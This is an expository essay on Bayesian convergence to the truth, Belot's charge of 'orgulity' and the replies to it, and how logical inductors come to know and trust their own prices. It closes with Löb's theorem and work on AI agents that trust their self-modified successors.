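The mathematician Joseph Doob proved a similar theorem about hypotheses. Suppose a learner sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and considers some claim about the whole sequence, such as that it contains infinitely many ones. Under her prior, the probability is 1 that her credence in the claim will approach 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

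Under a Bayesian learner's own prior, her credence in a claim about the sequence is a martingale. Because it stays between 0 and 1, it converges with probability 1. The limit is the credence she would have if she could see the entire sequence, which determines whether the claim is true.

The theorem covers only claims that the full sequence would settle. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives the example of someone who sees only the results of coin tosses and has to work out both which way the coin is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. A Bayesian can admit that she may never find out which kind of coin it is.

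Being certain of one's own success is much weaker than being reliable in the sense of *Formal Learning Theory*, which requires success on every allowed sequence. Someone who starts out certain that a coin has a 1/3 chance of landing heads is also certain that she will reach the truth, but she will do so only if the chance really is 1/3.

Giving some probability to every possibility removes this problem in some cases. If a process has finitely many possible outcomes, as a die does, and a learner gives some probability to every range of biases, then the evidence will lead her to the true bias with probability 1, whatever that bias is. If the process has infinitely many possible outcomes, giving some probability to every region of hypotheses is not enough. Belot reports results by David Freedman showing that most such priors, in a precise mathematical sense, fail for most of the hypotheses.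 Some priors always succeed, but a learner whose prior fails for most hypotheses is just as certain of success as a learner who has one of these.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Demski illustrates such a failure with a fair coin. A learner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin's chance of landing heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, and starts with credence 1/2 in each.

Heads is twice as probable if the chance is 2/3 as it is if the chance is 1/3. So each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After any series of tosses, the odds are

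2^(number of heads − number of tails) to 1.

| Heads minus tails | Odds for the 2/3 hypothesis | Credence in it |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 to 32 | 1/33 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 32/33 |

The learner's credence depends only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, so it is 2/3 after 501 heads and 500 tails, just as it is after a single head. Most people would conclude from the longer sequence that the coin is close to fair.

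If the coin is fair, then with probability 1 the difference between the number of heads and tails reaches every integer infinitely often. The learner's credence therefore rises above 32/33 and falls below 1/33 infinitely often. It is also close to 0 or 1 most of the time, because the size of the difference tends to grow. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 96 percent chance that the learner is more than 98 percent confident in one of the two false hypotheses.

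The learner is also miscalibrated. Whenever heads leads by five or more, the learner assigns heads a probability between 65 and 67 percent, but the coin lands heads half the time.

The learner's prior assigns probability zero to all of this. If the chance of heads were 2/3, heads would pull ahead by about one for every three tosses, and if it were 1/3, tails would pull ahead at the same rate. Under either hypothesis, the lead would eventually become permanent, and the learner's credence would settle on the truth. The two theorems hold for this learner but don't help it, because they hold relative to a prior that leaves out what is really happening.

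A small change to the prior would have prevented the failure. Suppose the learner had started with a credence of 1 percent that the coin is fair and divided the rest equally between the other two hypotheses. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, its credence that the coin is fair would be about 99.9 percent. But conditionalizing cannot add a hypothesis that the prior left out.

### Belot's charge of pride

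Belot argues that the fault is more general than the coin learner's narrow prior, which a defender of Bayesianism could blame. He charges that Bayesianism makes a certain sort of arrogance a requirement of rationality, and he calls this arrogance "orgulity", an old word for pride.

Belot's main example is a learner who sees an endless sequence of binary digits and has to say whether it is periodic, meaning it repeats one block of digits forever. She fails if her credence that it is periodic doesn't eventually stay on the right side of 1/2. He calls her open-minded if, after any finite amount of data, some continuation would bring her credence to at least 1/2 and another would bring it below 1/2.

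Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to the digits coming from a fair coin and divides the other half among all the periodic sequences, with 1/1,000 going to 010101…. Twenty digits of that pattern make her more than 99.9 percent confident that the sequence is periodic. A long enough irregular stretch then makes her confident that it isn't. An opponent who alternates between patterned and irregular stretches can keep her changing her mind for ever, much as an opponent choosing the colours of swans could defeat any method.

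Belot shows that the sequences on which a Bayesian learner fails are typical, in a sense that a game illustrates. Two players build an endless sequence by taking turns to add a block of digits. The second player tries to make the learner fail by adding digits, on each turn, that push her credence to one side of 1/2 and then to the other. He wins whatever the first player does. Yet the learner's prior gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which she fails.

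Non-Bayesian methods fail on this problem too, so Belot does not blame Bayesians for failing. His complaint is about their certainty of success, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If Bayesianism is right, a rational learner's credences must obey the standard laws of probability and change by conditionalization.
2. Any learner who meets these requirements gives probability 1 to ending up right about whether the digits are periodic.
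3. For an open-minded learner, failure is typical.
4. It can be reasonable for such a learner to think that she has some chance of failing.
5. So Bayesianism forbids a reasonable attitude and is mistaken as an account of rationality.

She can't solve the problem by choosing a better prior, because every prior fails on some continuation of every finite series of digits. If the sequences on which she would fail are few enough to list, she could move a little probability to them, but she would then fail on infinitely many others.

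Belot uses an example to answer the objection that rationality might forbid open-minded priors for such questions. He imagines recording, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the centre of Saturn. An astronomer who suspects that the moon's motion is chaotic, but thinks it may be periodic in some very complicated way, has good reason not to let any finite record settle the matter. Forbidding open-minded priors would not remove the difficulty anyway, because every prior faces a version of the problem that concerns calibration. Suppose we test a snow forecaster's calibration separately on the days when she gives snow a probability of at least 1/2 and on the days when she gives it less. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain of passing this test but fails it on typical sequences.

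### Replies to Belot

In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger accepts that the theorem needs careful interpretation but denies that certainty about an infinite limit makes Bayesians arrogant. He thinks Belot's worries largely disappear if we understand convergence as learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations.

The coin learner shows why this might help. By its own prior, the probability that the evidence will favour the wrong hypothesis is 33 percent after one toss, 21 percent after five and 12 percent after eleven. This probability is above zero for any finite number of tosses, so the learner is never certain that it will be right by a given date. But these figures come from the same prior, and they can be wrong. If the coin is fair, neither of the learner's hypotheses is true, yet it still gives a probability of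 less than 0.1 percent to the evidence failing to favour the true hypothesis after 100 tosses. Considering finite evidence therefore makes the learner less than certain, but doesn't make its self-assessment accurate.

Adam Elga denies that rational credences must obey countable additivity, one of the standard laws of probability. Under this law, if the possibilities on an infinite list are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them is true must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had already objected that this law rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. The tickets' probabilities would have to sum to 1, but they sum to infinity if each ticket has the same positive probability, and to zero if each has probability zero. De Finetti thought a reasonable person could regard such a lottery as fair, which requires giving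 each ticket probability zero but the whole set of tickets probability 1.

A Bayesian who gives up countable additivity can doubt that she will reach the truth. Suppose an ornithologist thinks it 50 percent likely that all the ravens she will see are black. Otherwise, exactly one is white, and its place in the sequence is equally likely to be any whole number. Each particular place then has probability zero, so she is sure that the first million ravens will be black in either case, and seeing them leaves her credence at 1/2. If all the ravens are black, it will stay at 1/2 forever, so she gives a probability of 1/2 to never reaching the truth. Elga constructs a prior that gives positive probability even to a typical set of failures, as Belot wanted.

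Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, defend and extend Elga's reply. They also correct a common misreading of Belot, that a rational person must always doubt she will succeed where failure is typical. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues read him this way in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* and argue that the requirement is self-defeating. It would forbid anyone to be certain that a coin is fair, because that means giving probability 1 to the frequency of heads settling at 1/2, which is not typical in Belot's sense. Nielsen and Stewart answer that Belot needs doubt only to be permitted, just as de Finetti did not insist that every lottery be infinite and fair. They agree that such doubt should be permissible, and conclude that Bayesians can permit it if they stop requiring countable additivity.

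*Deceptive Credences* (2021) objects that the finitely additive credences in question are deceptive, and that it is at least problematic to call someone modest for having them. For example, someone about to learn a whole number might think it equally likely that the number comes from de Finetti's lottery or from counting the tosses of a fair coin until it lands heads. Any particular number has probability zero in the lottery and a positive probability with the coin. So whatever number she hears, she will become certain that it came from the coin, and she knows this beforehand. Her credence that it came from the coin is now 1/2, but she expects it to become 1, which violates conservation of expected evidence and exposes her to the Dutch book about the manuscript.

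Giving up countable additivity therefore allows a learner to doubt that she will reach the truth, but it can also allow her to plan on being misled. It also doesn't help a learner such as the one with the coin find out that doubt is warranted.

### Simple and reflective belief

The discussion so far concerns what a prior implies about itself. A person who reasons by Bayesian rules can also ask whether those rules are good, and her answer need not follow from them. Demski marks this difference by distinguishing simple belief (reasoning by a rule) from reflective belief (accepting what would justify the rule).

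Demski takes the idea from results in logic by Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski. A consistent formal theory that contains basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency or define truth for its own sentences. So a philosopher who argues that set theory is the ultimate foundation of rational thought can show that it is consistent only by using tools that go beyond it, which is irrational by her own standard.

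A person can have either kind of belief without the other. Someone who judges everything by its consequences might notice that people who cultivate good character bring about better results than people who calculate consequences. She would then have simple belief in consequentialism and reflective belief in virtue ethics. Demski uses "reflective consistency" only for cases in which a person endorses the system she reasons with.

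A simple Bayesian obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes, but needn't have any view about why this is a good idea. A reflective Bayesian also accepts some justification for it, and Demski argues that the usual justifications rely on substantial assumptions. He thinks careful writers stated these assumptions as technical conditions, later summaries left them out, and readers went on reasoning as if they were true. He does not claim that anyone deliberately holds all of them.

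According to Demski, a simple Bayesian can believe that her credences might swing for ever and so prefer a different way of updating, such as settling on equal credences in the two hypotheses about the coin. The two-hypothesis prior gives endless swings probability zero, so her preference must come from an opinion that the prior leaves out. A person can have such an opinion, but a program consisting only of the prior and its update rule cannot.

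### What a reflective Bayesian has to assume

The boldest justification for using one's own prior is that it is the best there is. Expecting one's own forecasts to score best does not establish this, because people with different credences each expect the same of their own. Suppose my credence in rain is 0.7, and the penalty for a forecast is its squared error. By my credence, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 0.5 has one of 0.25. Every other specific forecast also looks worse than 0.7. Someone with a credence of 0.2 will find in the same way that 0.2 is best.

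The argument also fails for credences that I can't specify, such as those of a procedure that can factor numbers that I can't factor. Demski compares believing that one's prior is best to believing that it gives the actual frequencies of different possible universes, which mistakes one's picture of the world for the world itself.

A more cautious reflective Bayesian may grant that others know more than she does but insist that she can learn only by observing, never just by thinking. On this view, conditionalizing is the only useful way to change her credences. Demski sees no justification for this view unless the learner has unlimited computing power. Any other learner can discover a great deal by working out what her evidence already implies.

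A third assumption, called realizability, is that the truth is already among the learner's hypotheses. If the true hypothesis has a positive prior probability, the learner can expect to become confident of it and to make good decisions from then on. But realizability requires her hypotheses to include a complete and correct description of the world. The Solomonoff prior, a theoretical ideal, spreads probability over all computer programs that could generate the observations, but even it includes the truth only if a computer program could produce the world's behaviour. Demski once thought that the universe had to be describable by mathematics, but now thinks this could have been false.

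A weaker assumption is that one of the hypotheses predicts better than the others in the long run. For the Solomonoff prior, this means that some program is the best predictor, even if the universe is not computable. This assumption is much more plausible and provides most of the same benefits. But it fails for the fair coin, because the better record keeps switching between the hypotheses of 1/3 and 2/3.

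Finally, a reflective Bayesian may assume that she is calibrated, or could easily become so. Demski points out that calibration protects her from some simple mistakes, because nobody can improve the results of bets based on calibrated credences just by making her uniformly bolder or more cautious. Becoming calibrated also seems easier than finding the right hypothesis. Someone watching the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 might never think of the alternating pattern, but she could still see that a forecast of 1/3 for the next 1 is too low. Demski adds that being calibrated can be computationally very hard, so people's success in improving their calibration doesn't show that they are even roughly calibrated in general.

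Dawid's theorem shows only that a Bayesian is certain of her own calibration, which does not establish this last assumption. Acting on that certainty would prevent the improvement that makes the assumption plausible. In a log of the coin learner's forecasts, heads would come up half the time after forecasts near 1/3 and half the time after forecasts near 2/3. A learner that replaced both forecasts with 1/2 would be right about the coin from then on. The Bayesian learner could reconstruct this log from the tosses it has already seen, but given its prior, it would not make this correction.

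## What a logical inductor learns about its own beliefs

Every day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical sentences, while a deductive process proves more and more of these sentences. The definition of an inductor treats the probabilities as prices. If a sentence has probability 0.7, a trader can buy or sell for 70 cents a share that will be worth $1 if the deductive process proves the sentence and nothing if it disproves it. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling such shares. It must be efficiently computable, which means that the time it needs to work out its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders may depend on that day's prices but must vary continuously with them. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no trader can do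 this, and any sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

The criterion doesn't mention self-knowledge. But *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which introduced it and gave an algorithm for computing such prices, proves that an inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its own prices if its language can describe computer programs, as the language of arithmetic can.

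A sentence of arithmetic can refer to a price by specifying the program that computes it, because arithmetic has a formula for every program that links each input to its output. For a sentence φ, "the price of φ on day 100 is above 0.7" abbreviates the arithmetical claim that the inductor's program, given φ and 100, outputs a number above 0.7. Writing this claim requires copying out the code but not running it, so the inductor can price the claim on day 3, long before it computes the price of φ on day 100.

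The deductive process can eventually settle the claim by running the program, but perhaps not until long after day 100. On day 100, the inductor might assign φ a probability of 0.75 but assign only 0.2 to the claim that its probability for φ is above 0.7. It would then be like a rain program that prints one forecast and logs another. Nothing rules out this mismatch for a single sentence on a single day.

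### Introspection

The introspection theorem rules it out in the long run. Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write out efficiently, and for each day *n* an interval from aₙ to bₙ. Let ψₙ be the claim that the price of φₙ on day *n* lies between aₙ and bₙ. For any efficiently computable sequence of positive margins δₙ that shrinks to zero, there is a sequence of positive errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day *n*:

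- If the price of φₙ lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the price of ψₙ is above 1 − εₙ.
- If the price of φₙ is at or below aₙ − δₙ, or at or above bₙ + δₙ, the price of ψₙ is below εₙ.

Suppose the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and the margin has shrunk to 0.01. If the price of φₙ is 0.7, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that this price lies in the interval. If the price is 0.5, it assigns that claim a probability near 0. If the price is 0.605, the theorem guarantees nothing yet, because 0.605 is within 0.01 of the interval's edge. The theorem also gives no useful bound on how fast the errors shrink. On early days εₙ may be greater than 1, which makes the guarantee empty.

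A trader can enforce the first half of the theorem. Suppose that on infinitely many days φₙ is priced well inside the interval but ψₙ costs less than 90 cents. The trader then repeats these steps:

1. Wait for such a day and buy one share of ψₙ.
2. Wait until the deductive process has proved ψₙ, which makes the share worth $1.
3. Start again.

The trader gains at least 10 cents a round and never has more than 90 cents at risk, so it would exploit the market unless such days stopped occurring. The trader can see today's prices, so it doesn't need to run the inductor's program.

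The full proof has to replace the sharp condition "well inside the interval", since a trader's purchases must vary continuously with the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues use a weight that is 0 when the price of φₙ is outside the interval, rises linearly to 1 over a distance δₙ from either end, and stays at 1 further in. The product of this weight and 1 minus the truth value of ψₙ (1 if true, 0 if false) is always 0, because the weight is 0 if the price is outside the interval and ψₙ is true if the price is inside. Now work out the product with the *price* of ψₙ instead of its truth value. If the result stayed well above 0 on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by buying ψₙ in proportion to the weight, so the weight times 1 minus the price of ψₙ must approach 0. Let εₙ be this second product plus 1/*n*. When the price of φₙ is more than δₙ inside the interval, the weight is 1, so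 the price of ψₙ is 1 − εₙ + 1/*n*, which is above 1 − εₙ. The proof of the theorem's second half is similar.

By a related theorem, the difference between the inductor's estimate of its current price for φ and the actual price approaches zero over time. On day *n*, the inductor estimates a quantity between 0 and 1 by averaging its prices for *n* claims. On day 10, these are the claims that the quantity is above 0, above 0.1, and so on up to 0.9. If that day's price of φ is 0.65 and the inductor prices all ten claims about it correctly, it gives seven a price of 1 and three a price of 0, so its estimate is 0.7. The rounding error on day *n* is at most 1/*n*.

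The introspection theorem also applies to ψₙ, so the inductor comes to know roughly how confident it is about its own price, and so on for any fixed number of levels. This is an approximate version of the KK principle. The inductor needs a margin at each level, but its margins all shrink to zero, whereas Williamson's observer needed another metre for each further level of knowledge because her eyesight never improved.

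### A sentence about its own price

Beliefs about one's own beliefs can lead to paradox. The diagonal lemma, a standard result in logic, lets us write for each day *n* a sentence χₙ that is provably true if and only if its own price on day *n* is below 0.8. χₙ is similar to the liar sentence, "This sentence is false."

If the price of χₙ on day *n* is 0.7, χₙ is true, so a trader who pays 70 cents for a share will eventually hold something worth $1. If the price is 0.9, χₙ is false, so a trader who sells a share keeps the 90 cents. If the price differed from 0.8 by more than some fixed amount on infinitely many days, some trader could exploit the market. The price of χₙ on day *n* therefore tends to 0.8 as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this paradox resistance and prove it for every rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

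The proof uses a weight that rises over a distance of 1/*n*, but any efficiently computable distance that shrinks to zero would also work, such as 1/2ⁿ. So from some day onwards, the price stays within 1/2ⁿ of 0.8.

On day n the price of χₙ is either below 0.8 or not, so χₙ is either true or false. A trader who could tell which would make money, but traders can see the price only approximately. A trader who buys χₙ at about 80 cents gains 20 cents if the price is just below 0.8 and loses 80 cents if it isn't. These gains and losses balance if the price is just below 0.8 on 80 percent of days, since 0.8 × 20 and 0.2 × 80 are both 16. So the fraction of true sentences among χ₁ to χₙ keeps returning to about 80 percent, and if it converges, its limit is 80 percent.

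A trader that could tell exactly whether the price was below 0.8 could buy when it was and sell otherwise, and it would profit at any price. If its purchases instead vary continuously with the price, then at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells, it does neither. The inductor can set that price. After day *n*, anyone with enough computing power can calculate that day's price to as many decimals as necessary, and the inductor can then move the price of χₙ towards 0 or 1.

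The example also shows that no coherent reasoner can know all its credences exactly. Suppose a coherent reasoner were always certain and correct about whether its credence in χ was below 0.8. χ is provably equivalent to the claim that this credence is below 0.8, so the reasoner must have the same credence in both. If its credence in χ were below 0.8, that credence would have to be 1, and if it were 0.8 or more, it would have to be 0.

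The introspection theorem avoids this contradiction because it guarantees nothing about prices within δₙ of a boundary, which is where the price of χₙ ends up. The inductor becomes nearly certain that the price of χₙ lies between 0.799 and 0.801, but it can't reliably tell which side of 0.8 the price is on.

With 0.5 in place of 0.8, χₙ behaves like the weather that every deterministic forecaster fails to predict reliably, where it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half. A logical inductor is also deterministic, so it would fail a test that separated prices of 0.5 or more from prices just below. Garrabrant and colleagues do prove that an inductor is calibrated, but by tests that change gradually across such boundaries.

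### No expected net update

An inductor also has beliefs about its later prices. Let *f* be a rule that picks a later day *f*(*n*) for each day *n* and isn't too slow to compute, and write *m* for *f*(*n*). Let Pₙ(φₙ) be the price of φₙ on day *n*, and Eₙ the inductor's estimate on day *n* of some quantity. The theorem of no expected net update states that

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)) approaches 0 as *n* grows.

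This is an approximate form of conservation of expected evidence. If the inductor can predict the later price exactly, it should adopt that price now.

The proof starts on the later day, when the inductor's estimate of the current price of φₙ is close to the price itself, by the theorem about estimates. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that if the inductor will always value two quantities of this kind nearly equally on the later day, it must come to value them nearly equally on day *n*. Otherwise a trader could buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and wait for the gap to close.

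If *f* grows very fast, *m* has too many digits to write out on day *n*, so the inductor has to refer to the later day as "the output of *f* on input *n*". The proof shows that it comes to treat this description and the number *m* as naming the same day.

### Trusting later prices

The "no expected net update" property of a logical inductor, like conservation of expected evidence, constrains only the average of its possible future beliefs. Logical inductors also satisfy the self-trust theorem, a slightly weakened form of the reflection principle.

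For each day *n*, choose a threshold pₙ. Let wₙ be a weight that is 0 if the later price of φₙ is at most pₙ, rises in a straight line as that price goes from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, and is 1 above that. The theorem states that

Eₙ(truth value of φₙ × wₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ),

apart from an error that shrinks to zero. Dividing both sides by Eₙ(wₙ) gives, roughly, that the inductor's credence in φₙ, given that the later price will exceed pₙ, is at least pₙ. If it learned that φₙ would cost more than 0.95 later, it would give φₙ a credence of at least about 0.95 now, even if it currently considers φₙ unlikely. The division is informative only if the inductor gives the high later price a reasonable chance. If Eₙ(wₙ) is itself tiny, the error can outweigh everything else.

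Like Dorst's principle of Trust, the theorem requires the credence to be at least the threshold, but not to equal the later credence. In the proof, the later price of φₙ times wₙ can't be less than pₙ times wₙ, because wₙ is 0 unless the later price exceeds pₙ. The inductor's estimates satisfy this inequality on the later day, so they come to satisfy it on day *n* too.

A sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Let φₙ be true if and only if its price on the later day is below 0.5. The inductor comes to expect that price to be extremely close to 0.5 but, like the traders, can't predict which side it will fall on. φₙ is false by construction if the later price is 0.5 or more, so conditional on such a price, the inductor should give φₙ a credence of about 0, while exact reflection would require at least 0.5.

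| Condition on the later price | Estimated truth value of φₙ × weight | Threshold × estimated weight | Does the inequality hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5, sharp | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | No |
| Above 0.5, softened | 0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | Yes, nearly |
| Above 0.49, softened over 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.49 × 1 = 0.49 | Yes |

All the estimates in the table are approximate. In the second row, the estimated weight is close to zero because the later price will exceed 0.5 by at most a tiny fraction of δₙ. The softened threshold therefore lets the inductor trust its later prices in general and still disagree with them where a paradox makes them wrong.

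### Why provers cannot vouch for themselves

It is harder for a formal system that only proves theorems to show that its own reasoning is reliable. To do so for a sentence φ, it would have to prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true". Martin Löb's 1955 theorem limits when this is possible. As *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states it, if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, proves "if φ is provable in Peano arithmetic, then φ", it also proves φ. For example, nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. If Peano arithmetic could prove that the conjecture is true if provable in Peano arithmetic, it could also prove the conjecture itself.

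The argument uses another self-referential sentence:

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to "if λ is provable, then φ".
2. Suppose λ is provable. Then the system proves "if λ is provable, then φ". It can also check the proof of λ, so it proves that λ is provable. It therefore proves φ.
3. The system can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves "if λ is provable, then φ is provable".
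4. By assumption, it also proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Together these give "if λ is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to λ. So the system proves λ.
5. Since λ is provable, step 2 shows that the system proves φ.

If φ is a contradiction, the theorem implies that a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A system that proved, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if provable would prove every sentence, including the false ones. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't prove that its proofs of a sentence would be correct unless it can already prove the sentence.

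Step 2 relies on introspection: whenever the system has proved λ, it can prove that λ is provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that this introspection creates a problem for KD45, perhaps the dominant logic of belief. In this logic, an agent believes the logical consequences of its beliefs, knows exactly what it does and doesn't believe, and never believes a contradiction. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies to its beliefs. Because the logic rules out believing a contradiction, the agent believes that if it believes a contradiction, the contradiction is true. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction.

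A logical inductor avoids this argument because its introspection is only approximate and its beliefs come in degrees. Self-trust at a threshold of 0.95 allows about one mistake in twenty, whereas a prover that asserts its own soundness allows none. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests, more tentatively, that Löb's theorem also doesn't apply to estimators that revise their estimates as they receive new arguments. Such an estimator could raise its estimate of a quantity when it learns that there is an argument for the quantity being large, even before seeing the argument. It could lower the estimate again if a better argument turned up, whereas a proof system can't retract a theorem.

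### Trust in consistency

An inductor also comes to trust the axioms its deductive process uses. Let Con(*k*) be the claim that no proof of a contradiction from these axioms has *k* or fewer symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, if the axioms are consistent, the probability the inductor assigns to Con(*f*(*n*)) on day *n* approaches 1 for any computable function *f*. The result holds even for the Ackermann function, whose values quickly become too large for any computer to count to.

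Each of these claims can in principle be proved by checking every proof up to the given length. The inductor's only advantage is speed, because it recognises the pattern and becomes confident long before anyone could finish checking. It comes to trust other consistent theories in the same way, including stronger ones that can prove its own axioms consistent.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that learning to trust consistent theories is unimpressive by itself. A program that treats every theory as consistent until someone finds a contradiction would do just as well on those theories, though it would be wrong about each inconsistent theory until its contradiction was found. But if an efficient program lists one inconsistent theory a day, a logical inductor learns to distrust each theory on the day it is listed, even if the shortest contradiction is extremely long.

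The inductor doesn't become certain that no proof, however long, derives a contradiction from its axioms. The axioms can neither prove nor refute that claim, and the probability an inductor assigns to such a sentence settles strictly between 0 and 1. Similarly, if a program never stops and the axioms can't prove this, the inductor learns not to expect the program to stop within any computable number of steps, but never becomes certain that it will run forever.

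Consistency is also weaker than soundness. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic stays consistent if we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", but the result is not sound. The self-trust theorem covers trust in one's own prices, which is different from trust in the axioms.

### Self-knowledge as a consequence

None of these theorems requires a special faculty of introspection. A trader that profits from mispriced claims about the inductor's program could profit in much the same way from mispriced claims about a payroll program. The inductor learns about its prices because they are outputs of a program, and it learns efficiently computable patterns in what programs do. The only difference is that traders can see the inductor's prices for today, so they don't have to compute them.

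Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's price for each sentence settles on a limit and that these limits obey the laws of probability. They also prove that the prices are calibrated by the gradual kind of test. They assume that the inductor's language can describe programs only for later results. An inductor with a simpler language has no sentences about its own prices, so it has no beliefs about them, but it still meets the definition of a logical inductor and is reliable about the sentences it has.

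If the language can describe programs, every inductor must acquire this self-knowledge, because the general standard it has to meet also applies to sentences about itself. An internalist could take this as evidence that good reasoning requires self-knowledge, but BonJour's demand that Norman reflect on his clairvoyance is different, since it makes the belief about the President depend on a further belief about its source.

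The inductor's introspection also avoids the fault in Roxanne's test of her gas gauge, which was that the gauge could not have failed it. The deductive process checks claims about prices by running the program, and false claims cost the inductor money. Self-trust is weaker evidence of reliability, because the coin learner that considered only two hypotheses, both wrong, also expected its later credences to be right. An inductor's self-trust is better founded only because the condition that produces it also makes the prices reliable.

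### Agents that trust their successors

An agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor needs to trust more than forecasts. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent must approve in advance any judgement the successor might make. An agent that relies on proofs can't do this, because it can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. The paper's workaround is to let the successor think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting the parts of its code it may rewrite.

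Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to build a positive result on this observation. They ask when an AI system would keep its safety properties if it could change them. In their terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version using any of a stated set of modifications.

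The agents in Demski and colleagues' work follow updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy all at once, with a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that if a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. For every such policy, another behaves identically without self-modification and is therefore just as good. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single choice and never has to trust a later decision.

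The other version chooses each response separately, which can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, forgetting its first choice before making the second, and receives $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red both times. It might then want to turn itself into an agent that chooses whole policies. Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good. The agent then has no reason to modify itself, but they object that its trust in itself comes directly from an unjustified assumption that its decisions are good.

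Their third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision rule. It concludes that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the response to just one other observation, and can't force further self-modifications.
- Modifying oneself to take some action later is worth exactly as much as appearing to do so and then taking that action anyway.
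- The agent is certain that the best response to one observation, considered alone, is still the best when it considers a second response together with it.
- The agent expects "whatever turns out best" to be worth at least as much as the best specific option.
- The agent is certain that it will do whatever its decision rule selects.

The agent can't gain by forcing a particular later action, because it expects its decision rule to choose at least as well, and it already knows it will follow that rule. It doesn't need to know which action the rule will select. Demski and colleagues consider the fourth assumption rather strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

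The last assumption requires the agent to represent its method and recognize it as its own. The proof assumes this self-knowledge, whereas the inductor's knowledge of its prices follows from the criterion. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and note that the agent must form expectations about its own expectations, which ordinary probability theory handles badly.

Logical induction was designed for reasoning about logical claims that haven't yet been proved or disproved, but it isn't yet enough for an updateless agent. Such an agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's early beliefs, which it expresses as prices, can be almost anything. The agent would also need to consider every complete list of prices it might have later, but a sentence that spells out such a list is far longer than any sentence it currently prices.

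Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that addresses the second problem. It assigns probabilities to these very long sentences too, so that each day's change in prices is a Bayesian update on the new price list. Its prices must then obey conservation of expected evidence. Demski and colleagues consider the proposal incomplete, because an inductor could satisfy its constraints by assigning probability 1 to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's, even though its prices do change.

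## Whether a logical inductor knows which reasoner it is

A logical inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its own prices, but these are beliefs about what a certain program outputs, and it could hold them all without knowing that the program is its own. Bunthut pointed this out in a comment on the post *Reflective Bayesianism* (6 April 2021). Bunthut's side of the discussion appears in *All of Bunthut's Comments + Replies*.

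### The exchange

Bunthut began with Dutch books rather than self-knowledge. The criterion for a logical inductor is that no efficient trader can exploit it. Presumably, Bunthut argued, we care about efficient traders in particular because an agent can realistically learn, eventually, whatever someone can work out efficiently, and we believe this because we have an algorithm that does it. In that case, we could have asked directly what an agent can know, without bringing in betting. Demski replied that the criterion came first, and that the idea of avoiding exploitation soon led to the algorithm. Without the criterion, he added, the good properties of inductors would be a disorganised list.

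Bunthut also objected that the Dutch book argument for conservation of expected evidence assumes the agent has a model of itself among its hypotheses. Demski thought that logical induction dealt with this objection too, because it shows how a reasoner can have a model of itself.

Bunthut doubted that the inductor's model was really a model of itself. An inductor knows that its source code is a possible program, but not that the program is its own, or even, in the full intuitive sense, that anyone is running it. At some point it will consider the program that we know to be its own and conclude that the program's results are reliable, but Bunthut thought it would do so "only in the same way in which it comes to trust other logical inductors". The inductor would then be like a rain program that has the catalogue of rules and rates entry 17 highly, but has no information linking entry 17 to itself.

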